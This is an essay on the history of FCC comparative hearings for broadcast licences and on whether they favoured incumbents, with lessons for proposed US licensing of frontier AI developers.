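# FCC comparative hearings, incumbent advantage and the licensing of frontier AI developers

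## What a comparative hearing is and why it matters for AI licences

A comparative hearing is a trial-like proceeding in which a government agency ranks rival applicants for one licence and grants it to the applicant it judges best for the public. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio, television and telephone networks, chose broadcasters this way for about half a century. Stations that already had a licence nearly always kept it. Lawmakers in Washington are now considering licences for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The broadcasting record raises the question of whether government would favour established firms when deciding who may build or release these models.

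People have long complained that the FCC favoured incumbents, though they have meant different things by it. In *Central Florida Enterprises, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1979), an appeals court ruling on a television licence in Daytona Beach, Judge Wilkey found "a strong preference for renewal" in the Commission's history. In 1984 Judge Mikva wrote in *Committee for Community Access* that the same court had for years urged the FCC to put "some bite" into its hearings. The complaint was later applied to AI, after Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked Congress for an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability. Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, answered in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that licences are anti-competitive by nature and enrich incumbents, as the radio licences he once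 oversaw had done.

A fairer hearing might fix the problem Wilkey described, which concerned a choice the agency made between two applicants. It would not fix the problem Wheeler described, which arises whenever someone has a licence that others cannot get, however the agency chose the holder. Wheeler's evidence is also his own experience in office, not a count of cases.

### How a broadcast licence worked

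Two radio stations on the same frequency in the same area interfere with each other. The Communications Act of 1934 required every station to have a licence, which the FCC was to grant if doing so would serve the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Congress largely left the FCC to work out what that phrase required when two applicants wanted the same channel. This is discretionary licensing, in which officials judge each case under a broad standard instead of applying fixed tests.

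A broadcast licence ran for at most three years. The Act applied the same considerations to a renewal as to a first application, and it gave the licence holder no property right in the frequency. The Commission could also revoke a licence for reasons listed in the Act, after giving the holder a chance to be heard. In theory, then, a station that had been on the air for twenty years had no advantage at renewal over anyone else who wanted the channel.

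The Supreme Court was already sceptical of this picture in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission*, where Justice Douglas (1945) wrote, "Legal theory is one thing. But the practicalities are different." He said the Court had heard how hard it was for a newcomer to make the case needed to displace an established station, and he cited an early FCC decision on the point. The difficulty was therefore common knowledge before comparative hearings had properly begun, and it was part of the reason the Court required them.

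### The Ashbacker decision

In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station at Grand Rapids, Michigan, on 1230 kilocycles. Two months later Ashbacker Radio, which already ran station WKBZ in Muskegon on 1490 kilocycles, asked to move WKBZ to 1230. The FCC found that the two stations would cause each other "intolerable interference", so the applications were mutually exclusive, meaning that it could grant only one. In June it granted Fetzer's application after examining the papers, without a hearing, and on the same day it set Ashbacker's for a hearing.

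Each step had a basis in the Act. The Commission could grant an application without a hearing if the papers satisfied it, but it had to give the applicant a hearing before denying one. The Commission argued that Ashbacker had lost nothing, since the company could still show at its hearing that it would serve the public better than Fetzer.

Douglas thought that hearing would be empty. The Commission had stated in its notice that it would not grant Ashbacker's application unless Ashbacker won on every listed issue. One issue was how far its signal would interfere with Fetzer's, and the Commission had already called that interference intolerable. Ashbacker therefore carried "a burden which cannot be met". In substance, the proceeding was now about taking away Fetzer's licence rather than filling a free frequency. The Court held that when two good-faith applications are mutually exclusive, granting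 one without a hearing for both denies the loser the hearing that Congress had promised.

Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He saw no sign that the Commission had ignored Ashbacker, and thought it had tested both applications against the public interest, as Congress had asked, and found Fetzer's clearly better. He argued that nothing in the Act required the Commission to hear all rivals together, and warned his colleagues against assuming that an agency must work like a court merely because courts are familiar. The justices disagreed over whether a comparison made on paper by expert staff is enough, or whether the loser must be able to challenge it in an open hearing before either application is granted. The majority required the hearing, and this proved expensive.

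The ruling was also narrow. Douglas said that it involved "only a matter of procedure", and he offered no view on how the Commission should compare applicants in a joint hearing. He noted in a footnote that no FCC rule seemed to set a deadline for filing against an earlier application. Courts nevertheless applied the principle widely and quickly. In 1949 the appeals court in *Radio Cincinnati, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* already referred to the ruling's principle as "the now-familiar doctrine". The same year, in *Johnston Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Prettyman (1949) reviewed a joint hearing between a company that wanted to build a station and the owner of an existing one who wanted a different frequency and more power.

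The rule's most important extension was to renewals. Ashbacker and Fetzer had both asked for something new, but Wilkey records that the appeals court and the Commission consistently held that the rule covered renewals too. Anyone could then apply for a channel when its licence came up for renewal and demand a joint hearing with the station already using it.

### From filing to court appeal

The Daytona Beach contest shows the steps in a comparative hearing, and Wilkey's opinion gives most of the dates. On 31 October 1969 Cowles Florida Broadcasting, the owner of WESH-TV on Channel 2, filed to renew its licence. On 2 January 1970 a rival, Central Florida Enterprises, applied for a permit to build a new station on Channel 2, although WESH-TV was already operating there.

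More than a year later, on 10 March 1971, the Commission issued its designation order, the document that sends competing applications to a hearing and lists the issues for trial. It revised the order twice, the second time in February 1972. Some issues were standard ones from a 1965 policy statement. Under the diversification criterion, the Commission preferred applicants who owned few or no other media outlets. Under "best practicable service", it considered programme plans, past broadcasting record, technical capacity, character, and whether the owners would work full time at the station (the integration criterion). Two further issues concerned Cowles alone: whether it had moved its main studio without permission, and whether alleged mail fraud by five related companies counted against its character.

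An administrative law judge, an agency official who presides much as a trial judge does, then heard the case. Witnesses in such hearings testify live and face cross-examination (Ballotpedia, 2019), and the judge writes a decision that the commissioners can review. The decision had to cover every substantial difference between the applicants and weigh them together without a formula. The Daytona Beach judge, for instance, gave Cowles a "demerit" for the studio move but explained why it should not count for much.

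The loser could appeal within the agency. Some appeals went first to the Review Board, an internal FCC panel. The board heard the contest among three applicants for an FM station in Ventura, California, which Judge Wright later reviewed in court, and the contest for a new AM station in Lorain, Ohio, on which Wilkey wrote an earlier opinion. The commissioners made the agency's final decision. In the Daytona Beach case, they voted four to three to uphold the judge's decision for Cowles, with some changes.

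The case then went to the federal appeals court in Washington. The judges reviewed whether the Commission had compared the applicants fairly and given reasons that the evidence supported, and they decided that it had not. They vacated the Commission's orders and told it to reconsider, rather than picking the winner themselves. By then, about nine years had passed since Cowles filed to renew its three-year licence, and Cowles was still running the station.

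A delay this long favours the licence holder, who keeps earning from the channel while the challenger pays lawyers and witnesses for a chance at it. The FCC itself came to dislike trial-type hearings, though it still used them for some other disputes long after broadcasting contests had ended. In 2019 it proposed replacing live witnesses and cross-examination with written testimony and documents, noting that trial-type hearings were costly and slow for both applicants and the agency.

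### Three ways to award a licence

A comparative hearing is one way to award a fixed number of licences by ranking the applicants. Ranking makes sense only where licences are limited, as they were in broadcasting for physical reasons. Granting a licence to one applicant meant denying it to another, so the FCC had to explain why the winner was better, and it considered experience and past service in making that judgement.

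A threshold licence, by contrast, goes to every applicant that meets a standard set by the agency. The FCC does something of this kind for electrical devices. Wheeler's favourite example was Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal and so had to meet the agency's technical criteria. Approving it did not reduce any other toy's chance of approval. Some AI proposals have the same form. The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Commerce Department license independent verification organisations, private bodies that audit AI developers. An official would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its auditing plan was adequate, but would not compare it with other applicants.

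Governments can also award licences at random by lottery, or sell them, usually by auction, which favours whoever can raise the most money. Under either method, officials check that applicants meet basic qualifications but don't have to decide who deserves to win. The FCC eventually used both.

Wheeler points out that AI algorithms are not scarce in the way the airwaves are. One company's model does not jam another's, so developers would have to compete for licences only if a law or an agency capped the number of licences. Without that contest, officials would not need to rank applicants, but they could still favour some of them, because a threshold licence can leave a great deal to an official's judgement. An engineer can check whether a device meets a limit on radio emissions, whereas two honest officials could disagree about whether an auditor's plan is "adequate".

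### Two senses of "incumbent"

The word "incumbent" can mean two kinds of firm. One is a licence holder whose licence is up for renewal, as Cowles was in 1969. Cowles hoped to benefit from renewal expectancy, the credit the FCC gave a licence holder for acceptable past service. The other is an established firm, one already large or experienced in the industry, whether or not it holds the licence at issue. An example is a newspaper company with several radio stations that applies for a new television channel, for which nobody yet holds a licence.

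Ashbacker already had a station, a licence and a record in Muskegon, but Douglas compared it to "a newcomer who seeks to displace an established broadcaster" because Fetzer already held the permit for 1230 kilocycles, the frequency Ashbacker wanted. Fetzer had received that permit before building its station.

The FCC's criteria could also treat being established in the industry and holding the licence in opposite ways. In the Daytona Beach hearing, the judge gave Central the advantage on diversification because it owned no other media, while Cowles's parent company had stations in Iowa and Tennessee. Cowles's position in the industry counted against it, even though holding the licence counted in its favour. Saying simply that "the FCC favoured incumbents" confuses the two. No US law yet gives an AI developer a licence to renew, so any advantage for incumbents in the first round of awards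 could go only to established firms.

### Frontier developers and the state of US policy

Laws and bills define a frontier developer by what it has trained, then sort developers by size. In the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised, a frontier developer is an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. It is a "large" frontier developer if, over the previous three years, it and its affiliates took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The figures for a "very large" one are $5 billion and $10 billion. California's frontier model law, SB 53, counts a developer as large if its annual revenue is above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Larger developers have extra duties under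 these texts, so a start-up that trains a big enough model is a frontier developer from the first day of training but doesn't take on the heavier obligations until it grows.

As of early December 2026, the United States has no licensing statute for frontier AI, but it has something close in practice. Since an executive order in June, the federal government has reviewed some models before release, under a framework it had still not published in October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). OpenAI held GPT-5.6 to a limited preview at the government's request, and the Center for American Progress treats the clearance that followed in July as the start of formal government approval. Six companies have voluntarily pledged to the White House that they will hire outside safety auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will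 hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Congress has three frontier AI bills before it, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest towards a licence in the FCC's sense. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, under which a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

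## First awards of television licences, 1945 to 1965

Contests over vacant television channels are the closest broadcasting precedent for a first round of AI licences. After the Second World War the supply of unassigned frequencies shrank quickly. Judge Wright wrote in 1971 that the Commission was under heavy pressure to find criteria for choosing among applicants, and that it developed them through a series of hearing decisions. Established firms won some of these contests and lost others, often on similar facts.

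### What the FCC compared in the 1950s

KPMG's *History of the Broadcast License Application Process* (2000), prepared for the FCC, lists five things the Commission favoured before 1965: owners who lived locally, owners who would help run the station, civic activity, a broad mix of backgrounds, and past broadcasting experience. Hearings ranged well beyond these. In the first contest for Channel 5 in Boston the parties went into some thirteen factors, including studios, equipment and staffing, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Massachusetts Bay Telecasters, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1958). (The D.C. Circuit is the Washington appeals court that later reviewed the Daytona Beach case.)

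KPMG also writes that diversification of media control was never an officially stated objective before 1965. That seems too strong. An article in Broadcasting Telecasting (1954), a trade magazine, complained of a "diversity dogma", which it attributed to Wayne Coy, a former FCC chairman. Coy had said that the Commission was committed to preferring "a non-newspaper, non-multiple owner applicant" unless there were overriding considerations.

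Coy added that this preference had a different basis from those for local ownership and integration. The Commission favoured local owners who worked at the station because it expected them to keep their programme promises. Its preference for owners without newspapers concerned who should control the sources of news, and the Commission did not claim that such owners were more likely to keep their promises.

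If local ownership is only evidence that a firm will keep its word, better evidence can displace it. The best evidence is often the firm's record running another station, which only established firms have. If spreading ownership is a goal in its own right, a good record elsewhere doesn't serve that goal. *Comparing the Incomparable*, a 1976 comment in the University of Chicago Law Review, traces both approaches through the decisions of the 1950s. By its account, the Commission mostly treated integration and diversification as evidence of future performance until 1965, though it had begun to treat diversification as a goal by 1954.

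The applicants' promises were a poor guide to what they later broadcast. From 1954 the Commission gave heavy weight to the share of airtime that applicants offered to approved categories such as public affairs, and applicants responded by offering more. The comment cites an FCC sample of 35 comparative cases decided between 1952 and 1965. On average, the winners had proposed to give 31.5 per cent of their airtime to local live programmes, but their renewal applications showed 11.8 per cent. The sample does not show what kinds of firm won.

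### Newspaper owners won some and lost some

In 1954 the Commission gave a television channel in Tampa to the company that owned the Tribune newspaper. A losing applicant argued in court that the Commission had arbitrarily disregarded its own criteria, but lost in 1956. The comment cites Tampa as a case in which persuasive evidence that an applicant was reliable, most often its record at another station, could override those criteria.

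The Commission reached the opposite result in Sacramento the same year. McClatchy Broadcasting had several radio stations in California's central valleys, and its parent company published newspapers there. Its rival, Sacramento Telecasters, had no newspaper connection. The hearing examiner, as administrative law judges were then called, found McClatchy superior on every point except diversification, as Judge Miller recounted in the appeal. The examiner also found that McClatchy let its stations express their own opinions, so he saw no reason to count the company's size against it and awarded McClatchy the channel. The Commission reversed him because it considered diversification desirable in itself, and the court upheld the reversal.

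The criteria conflicted in the contest for Channel 7 in Miami. The principals of the winner, Biscayne Television, had controlling interests in both of Miami's daily newspapers and two of its radio stations. The Commission preferred Biscayne for broadcasting experience, past record and integration, but it preferred all three rivals on diversification and two of them on local residence. In the D.C. Circuit's *Sunbeam Television Corp. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1957), Judge Fahy pointed out that Biscayne's credit for experience and past record came in considerable part from its concentration of media, which was supposed to count against it.

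Fahy did not reverse the award on that ground alone. Biscayne's president and general manager, Mr Trammell, was a former president of the NBC network and still had a $25,000-a-year consulting contract with it that barred him from acting against NBC's interests. FCC policy was to keep local stations independent of networks, yet the Commission had not counted the contract against Biscayne. With the choice already close, the court sent the case back to the Commission.

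Some other newspaper interests did worse. In Oregon, an applicant part-owned by the Journal newspaper and radio station KPOJ lost, and the court upheld the result in *Columbia Empire Telecasters, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*. Television Digest (1953) reported that in Fort Wayne, Indiana, an examiner preferred the applicant WKJG to one whose principal stockholder controlled both local newspapers, although this was only an initial decision. However, the Boston channel went to WHDH, a company owned by a newspaper that also ran two radio stations.

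Counting the Fort Wayne decision, applicants with newspaper ties won three of these six contests. These results cannot be used to estimate a success rate. Most of the cases are well known because a loser appealed, and appeals probably over-represent close or badly explained decisions. The label "newspaper owner" may also leave out some established firms, since a rival without a newspaper might still own radio stations. The cases do show that the established firm did not always win the first award.

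They also lend support to Bernard Schwartz, a law professor who criticised the FCC in a 1959 article, *Comparative Television and the Chancellor's Foot*, for weighing its criteria differently from one case to the next. The title refers to an old joke about English courts of equity, that a standard left to each Chancellor's conscience is like a unit of length based on each Chancellor's foot. A speaker quoted in Broadcasting Telecasting (1956) had described much the same practice approvingly, saying that a preference for diversification might be "slight or substantial", depending on the facts, and that newspapers could still win, as in Tampa and Miami.

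Some variation is defensible, because no two sets of applicants are alike. The Commission's treatment of diversification is harder to defend, because it let diversification defeat an otherwise better applicant in Sacramento but let experience outweigh it in Miami. In 1965 the D.C. Circuit cited the Channel 7 case as one it had sent back because of the Commission's "apparent failure to apply consistent standards". Without fixed weights for the criteria, applicants could not know which of their qualities would decide a case, and this gave them a reason to look for other ways to influence the outcome.

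### Miami Channel 10

Four firms competed for Channel 10 in a dispute that began before the Commission in 1953. Broadcasting Telecasting (1958) identifies them as Public Service Television, a subsidiary of National Airlines; WKAT, a Miami radio company; L.B. Wilson, which owned radio station WCKY in Cincinnati; and North Dade Video. The Commission chose Public Service Television in February 1957, and the company's station was on the air by August.

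Early in 1958 a House subcommittee heard testimony about private approaches to Commissioner Mack. Thurman Whiteside, a Miami lawyer and boyhood friend of Mack's, had lent him $2,650. Television Digest (1958) reported that a former head of the airline's law firm had tried to bring Whiteside in as associate counsel, and admitted that Whiteside's friendship with Mack was a factor. Whiteside reportedly declined because he feared retaliation from Frank Katzentine, the owner of WKAT.

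Katzentine had also approached Mack. He testified that he went to Washington twice with a former mayor of Miami to see Mack, and that the head of Florida's utilities commission, a post Mack had once held, joined them on one trip. He said he never asked for Mack's vote, only that he "do what was right". According to Broadcasting, he also said that Mack described himself as "over a barrel" and offered to try to get released from a pledge. Witnesses contradicted one another on parts of this story, and Katzentine and the airline's president each accused the other of using pressure.

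The Commission asked the court to return the case, and a special master held long hearings. In July 1960 the Commission disqualified the airline's subsidiary, WKAT and North Dade Video, finding that each had "sought to influence the results by factors unrelated to the merits". The channel went to the only remaining applicant, L.B. Wilson, an established radio company from another state. Judge Prettyman of the D.C. Circuit upheld the decision in *Wkat, Inc. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (1961), reasoning that no firm's capacity to serve the public could outweigh the integrity of the hearing. Because L.B. Wilson won after its rivals were disqualified, its victory is poor evidence of how the FCC ranked applicants on merit.

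The Commission saw that granting Wilson a full licence without comparing it with new applicants would give it an advantage over them, but that closing the station would deprive viewers of a service. It therefore limited Wilson's licence to four months so that others could apply when it expired. Wilson went on the air in November 1961, and three new rivals had applied by the following May.

In December 1963 the examiner chose one of those rivals, South Florida Television, which had also been among the losers for Channel 7. The Commission reversed his decision in July 1964 and chose Wilson. By then Wilson had been operating for more than two and a half years on what began as a four-month licence. The Commission treated it as a licence holder seeking renewal, but one in a weaker position than usual because the licence was so short and Wilson had known that a contest was likely.

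*South Florida Television Corp. v. Fed. Commc'ns Comm'n* (D.C. Cir. 1965) affirmed this result, though the judges said they might have decided differently themselves. They accepted the Commission's statement that the credit for Wilson's record on Channel 10 was "minor in nature". They also accepted that the Commission had not directly counted the months on Channel 10 when it found Wilson superior in broadcasting experience and integration. By that account, Wilson won less because it held the licence than because the ordinary criteria favoured an experienced broadcaster.

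Judge Wright dissented. He thought any preference for Wilson violated the section of the Communications Act under which a licence creates no right beyond its term. City television stations sold privately for millions of dollars, and he blamed this on the Commission's general habit of preferring licence holders, which let buyers count on keeping the licence. He would have sent the case back for a decision without any preference. Whichever view is right, the four-month limit had not put Wilson on equal terms with its rivals, because the Commission still gave it some credit for having been there first.

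### The 1965 Policy Statement

Twenty days after that ruling, on 28 July 1965, the Commission published its Policy Statement on Comparative Broadcast Hearings. *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1973) reprints it with the separate opinions of three commissioners. The Commission wanted more consistent decisions and shorter hearings. It set two main objectives, the "best practicable service to the public" and the widest spread of control over the mass media, and explained how it would treat each factor.

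Diversification became "a factor of primary significance". The Commission would count part-ownership as well as control, and newspapers as well as stations. A holding would count more heavily against an applicant the closer it came to full ownership, the nearer it was to the town in question, the larger its audience, and the more important it was relative to other local media. But large holdings elsewhere in the state might count for more than a small weekly paper in the same town.

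The Commission called full-time participation by owners, or integration, "of substantial importance". It thought that the people legally responsible for a station should run it from day to day, and that such owners would notice changes in local needs. Part-time work earned much less credit, and consulting earned none. Posts such as general manager or programme director carried particular weight. Local residence added to the credit, and owners who already lived in the area gained more than those who promised to move there. Experience also added a little, but the Commission called it "of minor significance" because greater emphasis could discourage newcomers, and because inexperience, unlike concentrated ownership, is curable. A footnote on that point cites the Miami Channel 7 case. The integration criterion lasted until a court ruled against it decades later.

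The rule on past record did the most to remove the advantage of established broadcasters. The Commission would disregard a record "within the bounds of average performance", since it expected average service from everyone. It would give no preference to an applicant merely for having owned stations before. Only an unusually good or poor record counted, and the Commission would then ask whether the reasons for it would apply to the new station. An owner who had built an outstanding station by running it in person would not get full credit if he planned to leave the new one to others.

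The remaining factors were mostly limits on what the parties could argue about:

- Programme plans would normally stay out of the hearing unless an applicant could show a substantial difference that reflected "a superior devotion to public service". Minor differences in airtime percentages no longer mattered.
- Efficient use of the frequency could count where one applicant's engineering was better.
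- Serious defects of character could disqualify an applicant or earn it a demerit, but the Commission would not hear character evidence unless it had first made character an issue in the case. It wanted to stop hearings from becoming a search for "minor blemishes".
- Anything else required a petition showing that significant evidence would follow.

Under these rules Biscayne would have had a much weaker case for Channel 7. Its experience would have been a minor point, its principals' record would have counted only if exceptional, and its newspapers would have counted against it under a primary factor. It would still have had its integration credit. The Commission ranked some factors but gave none a numerical weight, writing that they "cannot be assigned absolute values". Commissioner Robert Lee, who voted for the statement, said that he did not feel bound by its weights and might still choose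 a newspaper owner who would do the better job.

Lee also doubted that the hearings identified a single best applicant. After taking part in hundreds of them, he wrote that in some cases any one of several applications could have been the "right" one. He described how an applicant hires a skilled communications lawyer, who studies past decisions and puts together an application that meets every criterion, and how a long and expensive hearing follows. By this account, the criteria rewarded applicants who could pay for good advice, whether they were established firms or well-financed groups of local investors formed to seek the licence.

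Commissioner Rosel Hyde, dissenting, expected the statement to make this worse because applicants would copy the Commission's model of a good owner until only trivial differences separated them. He thought it unreasonable to prefer a novice who took full charge of a station over a more prudent owner who hired professionals while learning the business. Commissioner Robert Bartley, the other dissenter, objected that the same factor might deserve more weight in one case than in another.

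The Commission seems to have followed its statement in contests between new applicants. *Comparing the Incomparable* reports that, as of August 1971, the Commission had not awarded a single preference for proposed programmes since the statement took effect. It concludes that the applicant closest to the model of a local, full-time owner with few other media holdings had an almost unbeatable case. This is evidence of how the Commission reasoned after 1965, but it does not establish how often newcomers won.

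By then many of the most valuable channels already belonged to companies that did not fit the model. The Commission said in a footnote that its statement did not attempt to deal with renewals, where it saw "somewhat different problems". Hyde replied that the Act made no such distinction. He asked whether the Commission was ready to remove a broadcaster with a clean record because a challenger organised to fit the formula had local owners who promised to run the station themselves.

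## The Boston Channel 5 case and the reaction to it, 1969 to 1971

In January 1969 the FCC refused to renew the licence of WHDH-TV, which broadcast on Channel 5 in Boston, and gave the channel to a new company called Boston Broadcasters. *Citizens Communications Center v. Federal Communications Commission* (Wright, 1971) states that the Commission had never before applied its comparative criteria at renewal and replaced a licence holder with a challenger. Station owners feared for their own licences and asked Congress for protection. Within a year the Commission adopted a policy that gave them much of what they wanted, but the D.C. Circuit struck it down in 1971.

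### A licence under a cloud

Four companies applied for Channel 5 in 1954, including WHDH, whose parent company published the Boston Herald-Traveler newspaper. *Greater Boston Television Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (Leventhal, 1970) describes two lunches that Robert Choate of WHDH arranged with George McConnaughey, the FCC chairman, while the contest was pending. By the second lunch, in the spring of 1956, a hearing examiner had recommended another applicant. Choate tried to hand McConnaughey a draft amendment to bills in Congress that would have limited the FCC's policy of spreading media ownership, which counted against WHDH. McConnaughey refused to discuss it. WHDH won the channel in 1957 and went on the air that year.

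The D.C. Circuit learned of the lunches during an appeal and sent the case back. A special examiner found nothing improper in them, but in July 1960 the Commission disagreed. It thought Choate had wanted to show the chairman that he was a responsible man whose application deserved favour. It set the award aside but did not disqualify WHDH, although it disqualified three Miami applicants the same month. WHDH stayed on the air under temporary authority while the Commission compared the applicants again. In September 1962 the Commission chose WHDH a second time, but gave it a demerit for Choate's conduct and a licence of only four months.

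When WHDH applied to renew that licence, the Commission gave rivals 60 days to file against it. Three did: Boston Broadcasters, Charles River Civic Television, and a company with largely the same shareholders as one of the original losers. The Commission later disqualified the third applicant. Choate died in December 1963, and the court sent the 1962 award back so that the Commission could consider what difference his death made. The Commission combined that question with the renewal hearing.

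### How WHDH lost

Herbert Sharfman, the hearing examiner, recommended renewal in August 1966. He conceded that WHDH would have done badly on the criteria for new applicants, but he thought nine years of actual service were better evidence than its rivals' promises. He was following FCC precedent. In the Hearst case of 1951 and the Wabash Valley case of 1963, the Commission had renewed the existing stations' licenses because, unlike the challengers, they had a known record of service.

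The Commission reversed Sharfman by three votes to one, with three commissioners not voting. Its opinion, *In the Matter of WHDH, Inc* (Bartley, 1969), described his approach as "an extraordinary and improper burden" on new applicants. Robert Bartley had dissented from the 1965 Policy Statement, but he now applied its rule that an average record earns no credit. The Commission accepted that WHDH's service was favourable on the whole but classed its record as average, noting that the station had sometimes avoided local controversies and had never broadcast an editorial. WHDH therefore received no credit for its nearly twelve years on the air.

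The Commission therefore decided the case on ownership. The Herald-Traveler company also had an AM and an FM radio station in Boston, so WHDH ranked "a poor third" on diversification, even after the Commission allowed for the city's many other media outlets. The Commission also cited an occasion when the newspaper held a leaked draft of a state crime report for several days, while staff at its own stations heard about the story only around midnight before publication. On integration, WHDH's owners took little part in running the station, whereas six shareholders of Boston Broadcasters proposed to work there full time. Charles River offered only one, which was the main reason it lost to Boston Broadcasters. The Commission also gave WHDH a demerit for not seeking approval when control passed from one company president to the next.

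The Commission itself doubted one of the winner's promises. It gave Boston Broadcasters a slight demerit for not showing how it would fill a proposed 36.3 per cent of its airtime with local live programmes. WHDH's renewal application showed 22 per cent, nearly twice the average at renewal for winners in the FCC's sample of earlier contests. Those winners had promised far more than they delivered, so Sharfman had good reason to distrust promises.

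Commissioner Robert Lee made a similar argument in dissent. He considered WHDH's record above average, but said that even if it was only average, the Commission should prefer a known record to speculative promises. He also thought it unfair to make a company forfeit its investment unless it had operated against the public interest. He quoted Rosel Hyde's 1965 warning about challengers organised to fit the formula. Hyde, now chairman, had voted against WHDH in 1957 and for it in 1962. This time he abstained, and said the choice was no easier than before.

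### How much the case proves

The January opinion seemed to require every licence holder to compete on the same terms as a new applicant. When it reconsidered the case in May 1969, the Commission wrote that WHDH differed from an ordinary licence holder. WHDH had operated mostly under temporary authority, its only licence had run for four months, and the Commission had expressly invited rivals to apply.

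The appeals court relied on that explanation when it upheld the decision in November 1970. Leventhal wrote that WHDH was "neither a new applicant nor a renewal applicant" in the usual sense. If the January opinion had stood alone, he wrote, the court would have had to ask whether the decision unlawfully defeated "legitimate renewal expectancies" that the Act implied. He thought the company could fairly bear some of the consequences of Choate's conduct even after his death, because an officer might hesitate to lobby improperly if his friends and investors stood to lose too. He saw no good reason for the Commission to have raised the newspaper's scoop, and he called it "bitter tea" when a company loses its licence because of a demerit, but he did not think either point changed the result.

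WHDH's defeat is therefore weak evidence that ordinary licence holders were in danger, and better evidence of what protected them. Sharfman and the Commission agreed on nearly all the facts and on how WHDH compared under the ownership criteria. They disagreed mainly about how much weight to give an acceptable operating record, and that disagreement reversed the outcome. The case also shows that the two kinds of incumbency can have opposite effects. Belonging to an established firm hurt WHDH on diversification, but already operating the station would have saved it under the older renewal cases.

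The contest for WHDH's channel had lasted fifteen years by 1969, the longest in the Commission's history according to *The Federal Communications Commission and Comparative Broadcast Hearings*, a law review note on the case. WHDH lost, but it had been on the air for more than fourteen years by the time it had to stop. The FCC ended its authority to operate on 19 March 1972, as Judge Coffin recorded when WHDH asked another appeals court for a stay.

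### The broadcasters' campaign and the Pastore bill

Commissioner Nicholas Johnson, who cast the third vote against WHDH, wrote that local citizens could now challenge "media giants" at licence renewal with some hope of success. He noted that networks, owners of several stations or major local newspapers controlled every network-affiliated station on VHF, the main television band, in the eleven largest American cities. The trade magazine Broadcasting ran a headline about $3 billion in stations going "down the drain". Owners had paid for these stations expecting the Commission to renew their licences.

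Few challenges followed. *Right to a Comparative Hearing*, a 1972 comment in the Duke Law Journal, cites a congressional staff study that counted eight challenges among about 250 television renewals in the year after the decision. That was about 3 per cent, and a challenged station did not necessarily lose its licence. The count may understate how many challenges an open invitation would have produced, though, because the Commission had soon described WHDH as a special case and Congress was considering a bill to restrict challenges.

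Senator John Pastore, who chaired the Senate's communications subcommittee, introduced that bill, S. 2004. It would have let rivals apply for a licence only after the Commission had refused to renew it. The Commission would have had to renew if it found that the licence holder had served the public interest and would continue to do so. More than 100 representatives and 23 senators quickly announced their support.

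Citizens' groups attacked the bill at Senate hearings in December 1969. Johnson summarised their testimony in a dissent from a July 1970 order, the FCC's *Policy Statement of Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970). Black Efforts for Soul in Television, a non-profit group that campaigned for Black ownership and better coverage, called the bill "back door racism" because it would keep minorities from owning stations in most large communities. The American Civil Liberties Union said the bill would "freeze out every underrepresented class in American Society".

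The objection was that the bill, even if it treated every future applicant alike, would preserve the results of earlier awards, from which Black applicants had gained little. The Commission had already awarded most of the valuable channels, and a group that could not afford to buy a station could get one only by competing for a licence at renewal. S. 2004 would have barred such a group from competing, however good its plans were, unless the Commission first found the current holder unfit to continue. The opposition slowed the bill, and many observers in the Senate came to doubt that it would pass.

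### The January 1970 Policy Statement

On 15 January 1970 the Commission itself adopted much of the bill's substance, without first asking for public comment. Under its *Policy Statement Concerning Comparative Hearings Involving Regular Renewal Applicants* (1970), a renewal hearing would begin with the licence holder's record over its last term. If the holder's programmes had been "substantially attuned" to the needs and interests of its area, and the station had no serious deficiencies, the Commission would renew the licence. At this stage, challengers could only point out the holder's failings. They would get a hearing on their own plans only if the holder failed the test.

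The Commission defined "substantial" service as solid service, rather than the minimum that would win renewal without a challenger. It would ignore improvements made after a rival applied, and a station could not pass by serving its area well only in the last year of its term. It also excluded cases like WHDH's, where special circumstances meant treating the license holder as a new applicant.

The policy removed diversification from most renewal contests. The Commission still endorsed diversification for choosing among new applicants, but thought it unfair to take a licence from a company for holdings that FCC rules had allowed when it won the channel. It preferred to make any needed changes to the industry's ownership through general rules that gave owners time to sell. Diversification had weakened established firms more than any other criterion in first awards, but it would stop applying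 once they had a licence and served their areas adequately.

The timing suggests that the industry's campaign helped produce this policy. The Commission cited the controversy and the Senate hearings as reasons for issuing it, and the Senate then put the Pastore bill aside. Johnson, who had helped with the drafting but dissented, described the result as a compromise with broadcasters' political power. Commissioner Bartley, who had written the WHDH opinion, voted for the policy. The Duke comment also describes the episode as possible evidence that the FCC was susceptible to industry pressure.

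The Commission replied that the 1970 policy was not new and came largely from the Hearst case. This was partly true, since WHDH had been the exception. But the challengers in Hearst and Wabash Valley had received a full hearing before they lost. The policy could deny challengers that hearing, so it gave broadcasters more protection than they had before WHDH's defeat.

### The argument over stability

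The Commission based its defence on how owners would behave if they could lose their licences despite serving the public well. Starting a television station took a large investment, and many stations lost money for long periods. Without the prospect of renewal for good service, some owners would stay out of broadcasting, and others would provide the bare minimum and take what profit they could before the licence expired. In its July order, the FCC added that a successful challenger might buy the old station's equipment, but this would not repay the owner's earlier operating losses. It also saw no sense in protecting only stations that were losing money, since that would hardly encourage good operation.

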